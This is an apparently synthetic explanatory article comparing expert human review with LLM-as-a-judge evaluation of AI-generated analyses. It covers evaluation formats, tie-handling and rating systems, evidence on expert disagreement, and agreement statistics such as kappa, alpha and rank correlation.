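# Evaluating AI-generated analyses: expert review and LLM judges compared

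## How generated analyses are evaluated

A generated analysis is a text in which a language model weighs evidence and reaches a conclusion. Examples include literature reviews, answers to doctors' clinical questions, reports on whether to buy a company's shares, and legal opinions. People who build or rely on these models have two main ways to find out how good the analyses are. They can ask experts who trained and work in the field to read them, or they can use a judge model, which is a second language model instructed to evaluate text. A judge model is faster and cheaper than an expert, but people disagree about how far its verdicts can replace an expert's.

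Suppose two AI systems are given the same one-line instruction to write a literature review of federated learning, a technique for training one model on data that stays on many separate devices. Part of comparing the reviews is routine, such as checking whether the cited papers exist and support the sentences that cite them. But if review A sorts the field by the privacy guarantee each method offers and review B by the kind of device it runs on, there is no answer key for deciding which is better. Zhao, Chen and colleagues argue in *LitReview Arena* (2026) that a review's structure is itself an argument about what the field is and how its parts relate. A good section on open problems also makes an argument, about which assumptions in the field are fragile. Older automatic measures such as ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, give little help because two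 excellent reviews might have hardly a sentence in common.

Most analyses have some elements that can be checked against an answer and others that can't. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a JPMorganChase benchmark of AI-written investment reports, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) explicitly separated the two. A forecast of next year's revenue can be checked against next year's accounts. There is no such answer for whether a report's argument is coherent, so they treated expert grading as the most reliable ground truth available for qualities of that kind.

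### Three formats

In a pairwise comparison, an evaluator reads two reviews and decides which is better. Zhao and colleagues recruited 105 researchers with experience of writing AI papers, matched them to topics they knew, hid the names of the systems and randomised which review appeared on the left. The researchers answered five questions about each pair: which review covers the literature more completely, which supports its claims better, which organises prior work better, which identifies more important gaps, and which they would rather have as a starting point. For each question, they could answer A, B, tie or both bad. The "both bad" option is useful because a preference alone doesn't show whether either review is fit to use.

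In numerical scoring, the judge rates each review alone, either on a scale of 1 to 10 or with grades such as poor, fair, good and excellent. Ten reviews need ten ratings, whereas comparing every pair of them takes 45 comparisons. However, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warned that single scores may miss small differences between two texts and are likely to shift more than preferences do when the judge model changes. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) also criticizes single scores for grade inflation, and describes two ways to give the model context, either by showing it the three most similar papers with their known scores or by having it score five papers together. Some evidence suggests that comparison works better for long reviews. In *Deep Literature Survey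 Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025), rankings from direct comparisons of surveys came closer to a ranking by citation counts than other methods did. Citation counts also depend on a paper's age and its authors' fame, so this is a weak test of quality.

A rubric is a list of criteria, each of which an analysis meets or fails. For the federated learning reviews, the list might include "explains what goes wrong when devices hold very different data" and "covers attacks that recover private data from a trained model". The score is the share of criteria met, and anyone who doubts it can see which ones the analysis failed. But someone has to decide in advance what a good review contains. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, rejected rubrics for this reason and had physicians compare answers instead. A review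 that organises the field in an original way gets no credit for it unless the rubric has a criterion that covers it.

Some evaluations also combine a grading scale with a checklist. Haque and colleagues graded investment reports from poor to excellent, but a report could get no better than "fair" if it omitted two or more of the core performance figures on the checklist for its sector.

### What goes into a judge call and what comes out

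Feng and colleagues published the full prompt they gave to three judge models, which is short enough to be a good example. They assign the model the role of an expert US physician evaluating a clinical decision support system and remind it that the user is a physician, not a patient. They then ask five questions, on clinical utility, accuracy, quality of sources, verifiability and completeness. Each has the same five options, from "Answer A is much better" through "about equal" to "Answer B is much better", and they tell the model to choose "about equal" only when it cannot tell the answers apart. The required output format comes next. This text is the same every time, and it is followed by a clinical question and two answers, without the names of the systems that wrote them.

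The judge model returns one line of structured data, with one option for each of five labels. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the model's word choices, to zero and randomised which answer came first. They supplied no reference answer, so verdicts on accuracy rested on the model's existing knowledge and its inferences from the two texts. Some designs do supply one, which Zheng and colleagues call reference-guided grading.

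Haque and colleagues use much longer prompts. Their prompt for analytical depth defines the quality, describes each grade with an example, and sets rules that cap the grade. For example, a report with no quantified scenarios cannot be "excellent". The model must ignore style and persuasiveness, give three to six short quotations as evidence, and write 150 to 250 words of reasoning. This reasoning makes the grade easier to inspect, but it is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the grade.

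For the two reviews of federated learning, a call would contain the instructions, the topic, review A and review B. The result might be "B" for coverage, "tie" for claim support and "A" for the remaining criteria. An evaluator can use the same model for clinical answers by editing the prompt.

### From single verdicts to a ranking

Evaluators collect verdicts across many topics and count the wins, because one verdict on one pair of reviews is weak evidence about the systems that wrote them. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, AI systems won 208 of 904 decisive matches (23.0%) against human-written drafts on overall usefulness.

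"Decisive" is an important word there, as it removes the ties. Other evaluations keep them. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, reported that experts graded 47.6% of the work of Claude Opus 4.1 as better than or as good as a human professional's, so a tie helps the model. In *ProReviewer* (2026), which compares AI-written peer reviews, a tie counts as half a win for each side. The choice can move a result a long way. When the physicians recruited for Feng and colleagues compared OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, which leaves 40.3% ties. The same verdicts yield four different headline figures:

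| Treatment of ties | Found in | OpenEvidence against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie is not a win | Feng and colleagues | 45% |
| Tie is half a win | *ProReviewer* | 65% |
| Ties left out | Zhao and colleagues | 75% |
| Tie counts with the wins | Patwardhan and colleagues | 85% |

Feng and colleagues also report the win difference, which is wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons. Here it is about 30 percentage points. An advantage of this measure is that it is zero when two systems win equally often, however many ties there are.

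With more than two systems, win rates depend on who played whom, and a system that met only weak opponents looks strong. Elo ratings, which come from chess, correct for this. Each system has a rating *R*, and the expected score of A against B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each comparison the rating moves towards the result:

$$R'_A = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets the size of the step. Suppose A stands at 1,200, B at 1,000 and *K* is 32. The formula gives A an expected score of 0.76. If A wins, it gains about 8 points; if it loses, it drops about 24. *ReviewerToo* (2025) applies this rule to a judge model's verdicts on peer reviews. The possible pairs there can approach a million, so only a sample of them goes to the judge.

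When ratings are updated one match at a time, the final ratings can depend on the order of the matches. *SciArena* (2025), an evaluation platform for answers based on scientific literature, avoids this with the Bradley–Terry model, which keeps the logistic relation between ratings and wins but fits all the comparisons at once. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. In the ProReviewer paper, the system of that name scored 1,272 for how well its reviews were grounded in the paper under review, and its nearest rival scored 1,118. That 154-point lead implies winning about 71% of the time, but the 95% intervals of the two ratings overlap slightly. The calculation is the same whether the verdicts come from experts or from a judge model.

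### The time experts need

The first reason to use judge models is that expert review is slow and expensive. For *GDPval*, experts compared finished pieces of professional work, often with several reference files, and a comparison took over an hour on average. An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes, worth about $86 at median wages. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes, so reviewing took roughly a quarter as long. The design called for nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At an hour each, that is about a year of one person's working time, although experts could rank several pieces in one sitting, which may have saved some reading.

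Investment reports take even longer to grade. In preliminary work, Haque and colleagues found that each annotator needed tens of hours per report. They had eight experts grade a sample of 32 reports, chose a judge model based on those grades, and used that model for the grading in their main experiments.

At the other extreme, the physicians who compared clinical answers for Feng and colleagues took a median of 127 seconds per submission. The mean was 291.5 seconds, so a few very long sessions must have raised it. These answers ran to a page or less, so the gap between two minutes and tens of hours reflects the length of the texts as well as how carefully they were read. Reviewers also have to be recruited, and the work has to be repeated whenever the systems change. OpenEvidence, which ran the data collection although its own tool was among those compared, emailed 12,000 physicians to obtain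 149 who completed the evaluation.

### How judge models came into use

Zheng and colleagues also started from cost. In 2023 they called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly" and gave the alternative its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions ranging from a travel blog post about Hawaii to school algebra. Six chat models answered the questions, and then both GPT-4 and 58 people compared the answers in pairs.

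On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 and a human gave the same verdict 85% of the time, while two humans did so 81% of the time. Those figures exclude ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed, so the 85% rests on only 859 of 1,343 votes. With these included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans, where random verdicts would agree 33% of the time. The 58 human judges were mostly graduate students, whom the paper counts as experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers. They were seldom specialists in what they judged, though the questions were so general that they hardly needed to be. Their verdicts were not very firm. When they were shown GPT-4's reasoning in cases where it disagreed with them, they found it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to switch 34% of the time.

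A 2023 study showed that a strong model could predict ordinary readers' preferences among chat answers about as well as another reader could. Developers of specialist benchmarks soon adopted the method. Haque and colleagues cite the study as the template for their grading of investment research. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader for *GDPval* that agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other, with a gap of about five percentage points. They still declined to call it "a full substitute" for expert graders.

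### The argument for replacing experts

Papers that use a judge model in place of experts seldom spell out their reasoning in full. Put as premises, it runs as follows:

1. Expert verdicts are the right standard for the quality of an analysis.
2. Agreement with experts measures how well a judge model meets that standard.
3. Judge models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other.
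4. That agreement will hold for new systems and new texts.

If all four claims are true, using a model as the judge loses little. The MT-Bench result supports only the claim about levels of agreement, and only for general chat, so the other three need separate evidence.

If two researchers who both know federated learning disagree about whether review A or B is better, it is unclear what a judge model should match. One of them may have misread a draft, or they may want different things from a review. A judge model can also agree with experts without understanding the subject. For example, one that always chose the longer review would agree with them whenever they preferred it. Feng and colleagues found that their judge models agreed most closely with the physicians on completeness, where both tended to favour longer answers.

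The premise about new systems matters most in practice, because experts can only have judged systems that already exist. In the 2023 data, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from about 70% for pairs of models close in quality to nearly 100% for pairs far apart. Any high agreement figure may therefore come partly from easy comparisons, while a developer choosing between two strong systems of the same generation will mostly face hard ones.

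## What an expert's verdict is worth

The case for judge models assumes that expert verdicts are the right standard. How well that assumption holds depends on what the expert is reporting. Suppose a federated learning researcher marks down literature review A. The review may make a false claim, such as crediting a method with a privacy guarantee it lacks. It may break a professional norm by leaving out how its author chose the papers. Or the researcher may simply prefer how review B sorts the field.

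Experts have a different kind of authority in each case. The privacy guarantee is a fact about the method, and although an expert is a good person to ask about it, a student with a counterexample can prove the expert wrong. Experts have more authority over norms, because a profession largely sets its own, but any one member can misapply them. A preference can't be wrong, but it shows only what one person likes and may come from something as superficial as the length of the text. If a judge model and an expert disagree about the guarantee, one of them has made a mistake, but perhaps neither has if they disagree about which review makes the nicer starting point.

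Review forms tend to combine several qualities in one score. In 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asked its reviewers to comment on technical quality, clarity, originality and significance, and then to give the paper one score from 1 to 10. Two reviewers could agree on all four qualities but weight them differently, and so score the paper several points apart. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) suspect that reviewers do weight them differently and that this causes some of their disagreement.

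### Two committees, the same papers

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NIPS 2014, randomly chose about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%.

The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and this time the committees did not know that anyone else was reading the same paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. That figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

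Most submissions are rejected, so even two committees that accepted papers by lottery would agree on most of them. At the 2021 acceptance rate, they would disagree on 35.1%. The real committees disagreed only about a third less often than that. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

The two committees agreed least about the best papers. One marked 29 papers for an oral or "spotlight" presentation and the other marked 25, with only 3 in common. When Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later, higher scores went with more citations among the rejected papers they could trace, though weakly (a correlation of 0.22), and there was no correlation among accepted papers. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to find, and citations are a crude measure. Still, both results suggest that experts recognise weak work more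 reliably than they rank strong work, and a developer choosing between two good AI systems needs them to do the latter.

Cortes and Lawrence also estimated how much of a single reviewer's score other reviewers would share. They modelled the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i* as

$$y_{ij} = f_i + b_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

where *f* is the part common to all reviewers of the paper, *b* is the reviewer's general leniency, and *ε* is whatever remains. The estimated variances were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, then, about half of the variation in scores came from the paper and half from the particular reviewer's view of it. Cortes and Lawrence call that second half subjective. The word may suggest too much, because a considered opinion and a misread proof both end up in *ε*.

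### Why experts disagree

Haste probably explains some of the remainder. In 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and more generous, and their writers were less confident in them. The experiment was too small to show whether late reviews made the committees split more often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a cleaner test of inconsistency, in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. On atypia, a borderline finding of abnormal cells, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. Inattention or uncertainty about a hard slide might explain that, but differences of training or outlook cannot, since each pathologist was compared only with their own earlier diagnosis.

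Psychiatrists' professional judgements of AI responses can differ widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. They had practised together on the rating scales for 90 minutes and did not know which model had written each response. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from the raters, was only 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities they rated. It was 0.20 even for correctness, meaning conformity with clinical evidence, so asking a separate question about facts did not by itself produce agreement.

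In interviews, the psychiatrists described the priorities behind their scores. One cared most about avoiding harm, another about whether the person would go on to seek help, and a third about whether the advice suited the person's culture and circumstances. They disagreed most about whether a response made its own limits clear. The third psychiatrist gave high marks only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5. The first was satisfied if a response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the first gave a 4.

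More careful reading would not have closed that gap, because each psychiatrist had a coherent reason for their ratings and applied it consistently. Three people are too few to show whether the differences reflect schools of thought or personal habits, and the correlations may be low partly because the responses were similar in quality.

Gaps in an expert's knowledge of a sub-field are harder to catch, because the expert usually doesn't notice them. The best evidence comes from the NeurIPS area chairs, who oversaw the reviews. After the 2021 decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed, and received comments on 99 of these papers. In some cases one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as a wrong proof or very similar earlier work. A reviewer who doesn't know the earlier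 work will naturally think the paper is original. The organisers do not say how many of these problems were missed through ignorance and how many through hurried reading, and for a wrong proof it could be either. Agreement within a panel offers little protection, since on 24 papers the members of each committee agreed with one another but the two committees reached opposite decisions.

### Verdicts on a proposal and how it turns out

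Two experts who agree may both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that committees would be perfectly consistent if they accepted papers for having many references. Verdicts can be checked against outcomes, but for most texts somebody must first carry out what the text proposes. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid people to do this.

Si and his co-authors started from an earlier study in which experts had scored written proposals for research on prompting language models. Human researchers had written some of the proposals, and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had generated the others. The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from topics the researcher preferred. Humans had written 19 of these ideas, and the AI agent had generated 24. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the method.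 They spent an average of 103 hours each on their projects and wrote up the results in short papers. Then 58 expert reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

| Mean score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
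| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures as proposals, but lower on all four as finished projects. The gap between the finished projects is not statistically significant when each project counts once. However, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure. On effectiveness, the AI ideas lost 1.9 points, while the human ideas lost almost nothing.

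Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the experiments would work. One called the outcome hard to predict, then said the paper would deserve acceptance if the experiments succeeded. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results and noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that hardly anyone had raised before. Reviewers had also given some AI proposals credit for expensive plans, such as having native speakers rate the outputs, which the researchers later replaced with automatic grading. This happened to six AI ideas, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

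The experts tended to overrate the proposals. More reviewers per proposal would only have measured that bias more precisely, and a judge model that matched the reviewers perfectly would have reproduced it. The size of the gap may not carry over to newer models or to research that isn't about prompting, and the later scores are also expert verdicts, though they were based on results. But an expert can similarly be convinced by an investment report that recommends a share, or a clinical answer that recommends a treatment, before anyone knows the outcome.

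### Reasons that lawyers would accept

An expert's verdict is worth more when the question is whether a text meets a standard of the expert's own profession. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in a case. They used two automatic methods to extract the passages that drove the predictions, and asked legal experts whether those passages amounted to reasons.

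One expert picked out supporting passages by hand from ten cases. A second expert read 30 sets of passages, three for each case, consisting of the first expert's selection and the output of each of two methods. The second expert judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was sufficient to conclude that one had occurred. Nine of the ten sets from one method met neither criterion, as did seven of the ten from the other. Many passages were fragments such as "stated that, based" or half a date.

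The extracted passages had looked much better on an automatic measure of how far the classifier's confidence drops when they are deleted from the case. The stronger method scored 0.78, against 0.45 for passages picked at random. Its passages evidently mattered to the classifier, but they weren't reasons that a lawyer could use.

The main disagreement in the study is therefore between the expert and the extraction methods. The lawyers also disagreed somewhat with each other during training, when several of them judged whether individual passages from five other cases supported a violation. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for passages from one method and 0.53 for passages from the other. Namazov and his co-authors later dropped this question because single passages gave the experts so little information.

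They also gave the 30 sets to three open-weight judge models from 2023 and 2024. On the same kind of scale, Llama 3.1 70B agreed with the expert at 0.40 on whether the passages were sufficient and 0.29 on whether they supported a violation. Mixtral 8x7B reached 0.22 and 0.03, and Gemma 2 27B did slightly worse than chance on both. Showing the models four of the expert's verdicts as examples raised Gemma's agreement on sufficiency to 0.20 but lowered Llama's to 0.30.

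With only 30 sets, these figures are very uncertain, and the interval around Llama's 0.40 runs from 0.05 to 0.71. Much stronger models now exist. No second lawyer judged the sets, so we don't know whether another lawyer would have scored higher than 0.40.

### What improves expert review

Giving experts cases in their own specialty is the obvious way to address gaps in their knowledge, but there is little direct evidence that it helps. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on AI answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, and found that physicians working within their specialty disagreed no less than others. But they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases he or she had received, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Evaluators can at least ask experts how well they know the topic. The NeurIPS review form does this with a confidence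 score, whose lowest level covers papers outside the reviewer's area.

Their clearer result is that physicians disagreed about twice as often when a conversation lacked necessary context or had ambiguous wording (28.0% of cases) as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%) or when the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4%). Missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but an evaluator can fix it. For the two literature reviews, that might mean telling the experts each review's intended readers and purpose.

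Blinding prevents the reputation of a system or an author from influencing the verdict. Si and colleagues needed it because reviewers who knew which ideas came from an AI could have scored them higher or lower for that reason alone. Blinding does not remove differences in outlook between reviewers, as the psychiatrists showed.

Written reasons let others check a verdict. Without the interviews, the third psychiatrist's long column of 2s would have looked like carelessness. Reasons also help evaluators improve their instructions. The legal experts labelled three pilot decisions independently, met to discuss where they differed, and then revised the guidelines. Cortes and Lawrence recommend that reviewers score qualities such as rigour and originality separately, and that the committee combine the scores using an agreed rule, so that reviewers no longer each apply private weights.

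Adding raters helps when their errors are independent, because errors in different directions cancel out. In the psychiatry study, reliability rose from 0.27 for a single rater to 0.53 for the average of three. By the same arithmetic, it would take eight or nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, which Jafari and colleagues treat as the threshold for excellent reliability. But an average can mislead. The average of a 4 and a 2 is a 3, which neither the first psychiatrist nor the third would have given. When experts differ on principle, reporting both verdicts is more informative.

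The remaining option is adjudication, in which the experts discuss their differences or someone else decides. For *MiraMind* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about mental health, two evaluators first rated each item separately. They agreed on 83% to 92% of items, depending on the quality being rated, and settled the rest by discussion. Rating separately first is important because it leaves a record of how much the evaluators disagreed.

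At NeurIPS in 2021, the organisers accepted a paper reviewed by two committees if either wanted it, unless it had a fatal flaw. They rejected four papers for such flaws. For two more, the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal, so they jointly set conditions for acceptance, which both papers met. Adjudication suits disputes like these, where one side can point to the error. In other disputes, seeing the opposing reviews seldom changed the chairs' minds. In 7% of their answers, chairs conceded that the other committee had been right, while in 45% they stood by their own decision.

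### Whether a fallible standard is empty

Experts contradict each other, and sometimes themselves, but the evidence suggests that agreement with them still means something. The NeurIPS committees did clearly better than a lottery, and 48% of the chairs' answers described the split paper as a borderline case with no real disagreement behind it. Chairs could also mark a decision as a close call when they made it. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted split decisions as agreement if either one was a close call, the share of split papers fell from 23.0% to 16.0%.

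Physicians in the HealthBench data likewise agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about the middling ones. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by the physicians' own votes. The pattern was weaker but still present after they corrected for that.

Expert verdicts can reveal a judge model's mistakes. If five experts independently reject a literature review for the same false claim, a judge model that praises the review is very probably wrong. If they split three to two over how the review organises the field, the model's agreement with the majority is little evidence of skill. On factual claims, a proof or a source can show that even all five experts are wrong.

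Some inconsistency may be worth keeping. Cortes and Lawrence argue that if reviewers are bound to make errors, they should make different ones, so that no type of paper loses out every time. One expert may dislike an unusual review of federated learning that the next expert likes, but if a single judge model grades all the reviews, it may give unusual ones a low grade every time.

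## Measuring agreement between a judge model and experts

The case for judge models also assumes that agreement with experts shows how good a judge model is. Whether it does depends a good deal on how evaluators calculate agreement. The same verdicts can make a judge model look nearly perfect or only moderately reliable, and one common comparison with experts favors the judge model.

### Percent agreement and kappa

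The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which an expert and a judge model give the same verdict. But two raters can agree often without reading anything. Suppose an expert and a judge model each pass 90% of a set of literature reviews at random. On average, they both pass 81% of the reviews (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail 1%, so they agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement the two raters would reach by guessing at their usual rates, then

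$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If the expert and the judge each pass 90% of the reviews, they would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

Out of 100 reviews, the expert and the judge both passed 85, both failed 5, and disagreed on the other 10. The judge caught only five of the ten reviews the expert rejected, which is a poor result if its job is to catch bad reviews.

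Kappa also depends on how lopsided the verdicts are. If the expert and the judge each passed half of the reviews, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. This dependence makes kappas from different datasets hard to compare, and no single value is good enough everywhere. Evaluators therefore tend to compare the judge's kappa with the experts' kappa with one another. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepSurvey* for a system that writes literature reviews. Their judge model had a kappa of 0.65 with human experts, whose kappa with one another was 0.70.

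### Grades and rank correlation

When raters give grades, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha can weight disagreements by their size. It also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between ratings from the whole set, regardless of item. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Alpha is negative when raters disagree more than expected by chance.

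Rank correlation ignores the grades themselves and compares only the order in which two raters put the items. Kendall's tau takes every pair of items and counts the pairs that the raters order the same way (*C*) and the pairs they order differently (*D*). Without ties, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Spearman's rho, the other common choice, is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

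A judge model can have a perfect rank correlation with an expert without ever giving the same grade. If the expert gives four reviews 5, 4, 3 and 2 and the judge gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, both tau and rho are 1. Such a judge is good enough for choosing the best review but not for deciding which reviews deserve at least a 4. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judge models had a correlation of 0.80 or more with human ratings, but only 27 of those 36 reached the top tier once the comparison used kappa. Rank correlation also works poorly with ties, which are inevitable on a short scale. If a rater grades 100 reviews from 1 to 5, at least 20 must get the same grade.

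*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection to using chance-corrected measures for models. Statisticians designed these measures for people, whose mistakes tend to vary from one attempt to the next, but models tend to repeat theirs. For each of thousands of sentence pairs, the researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet 20 times whether one sentence followed from the other. Its answers agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.96, but its majority answer agreed with the human majority at only 0.72. Getting the same verdict from a judge model again is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is right.

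### Agreement with which humans

The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of measure. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles that both experts and crowdworkers had rated on four qualities. Depending on the quality, scores from one judge model, Qwen2.5 32B, correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average rating of the three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with that of the five crowdworkers.

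Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. But which system had written the summary accounted for only about 1% of the variation in their ratings, compared with 18% to 34% for the experts. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge model did, so a better judge model would probably still have disagreed with the crowdworkers.

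Narayanan concludes that consistency within a panel does not show that the panel is measuring the right thing. It is impossible to tell from the data which panel was right, and the experts had the advantage of seeing each other's first scores before finalizing their own. Still, readers learn little from a report that a judge model "agrees with humans" unless it also describes who those humans were.

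### Single verdicts and rankings of systems

Evaluators distinguish item-level agreement, which is how often a judge model and experts give the same verdict on individual analyses, from system-level agreement, which is how closely the system rankings based on those verdicts match. High agreement at one level does not guarantee it at the other. A developer choosing between two systems may accept a judge model that often errs on individual analyses, as long as it ranks the better system first.

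Suppose systems A and B each write 100 reviews of federated learning. Experts pass 70 of A's and 60 of B's. An erratic judge model gets a random 30% of its verdicts wrong. A biased judge model fails every review that has no comparison table, including 15 of A's good reviews, and gets all its other verdicts right.

| | Experts | Erratic judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews passed, system A | 70 | 58 | 55 |
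| Reviews passed, system B | 60 | 54 | 60 |
| Agreement with experts on single reviews | | 70% | 92.5% |
| Kappa with experts | | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| System ranked first | A | A | B |

The erratic judge's mistakes affect both systems in the same way, so they shrink A's lead from ten reviews to four without reversing it. A developer could still use its verdicts, but would need about seven times as many reviews to be as sure of the result. The biased judge makes only 15 mistakes in 200 verdicts, but all of them count against A, so more reviews would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

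Real judge models show both patterns. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five of them judge 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Every judge had low agreement with the users' votes on single pairs, with a median kappa of 0.22. Han and Kim then used the verdicts to rank the nine systems that had written the answers, and compared each judge's ranking with the users' ranking. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each had a tau of 0.89, meaning that each put only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems in the wrong order. GPT-6 Luna had a tau of 0.17, with 15 pairs in the wrong order. The median tau was 0.67, below the 0.8 that Han and Kim had predicted it would exceed.

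They also tested how many verdicts a judge needed before it reliably picked the same winner as the users. They used the 23 pairs of systems in which one system had won at least 60% of the users' votes. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts for 22 of these pairs, while it took 50 or more of the users' own votes to settle eight of them. Luna failed to match the users on 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 failed on eight. Those two models' disagreement with the users looks more like a consistent difference in preferences than noise. The models may not be at fault, because the standard is a single user's vote, and that user is seldom an expert and may have preferred the worse answer.

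Averaging scores over many answers doesn't always produce good agreement between judge models and human raters. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares the two on traits that chat models show in their answers. The correlations on single answers ran from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Averaging over all of each model's answers raised the correlations substantially, but agreement on deference stayed poor. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make charts, measures agreement separately for single criteria, whole tasks and the final ranking of agents, which is a good example to follow.

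### The advantage of a pooled label

When several experts review the same analyses, evaluators usually pool the experts' verdicts into one label, by majority, median or mean, and compare the judge model's verdict with it. They then report how often the experts agree with each other as a reference point. This comparison favours the judge because pooling cancels out some of the experts' mistakes.

Suppose each expert gives the right verdict on 80% of reviews and their mistakes are independent. Two experts are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of the reviews. The majority of five such experts is right on 94%. A judge model that is also right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes, agrees with this majority on 77% of the reviews. Comparing 77% with 68% makes the judge look better than an expert, although the two are equally accurate. A sixth expert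 would also agree with this majority on 77% of the reviews.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which researchers had GPT-4 rate commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe a change to their code. GPT-4's correlation with the average of six people's ratings was close to the correlations between pairs of those people, and the researchers took this as a sign of comparable performance.

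The distortion is greatest on disputed items. If one expert passes a review and another fails it, their agreement on that review is zero, while a coin toss always agrees with one of them. Elangovan and colleagues found the same effect in their sentence pairs, where Claude 3 Sonnet looked better relative to the people the more the people disagreed. Over all items, the model's alpha with the human majority was 0.72 and the alpha among the people was 0.70, which makes the two look about equal. On the most disputed items, the model's alpha was 0.37 and the people's was 0.04. On the 58% of items where all five people gave the same answer, the model's was only 0.83.

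### Holding out a human rater

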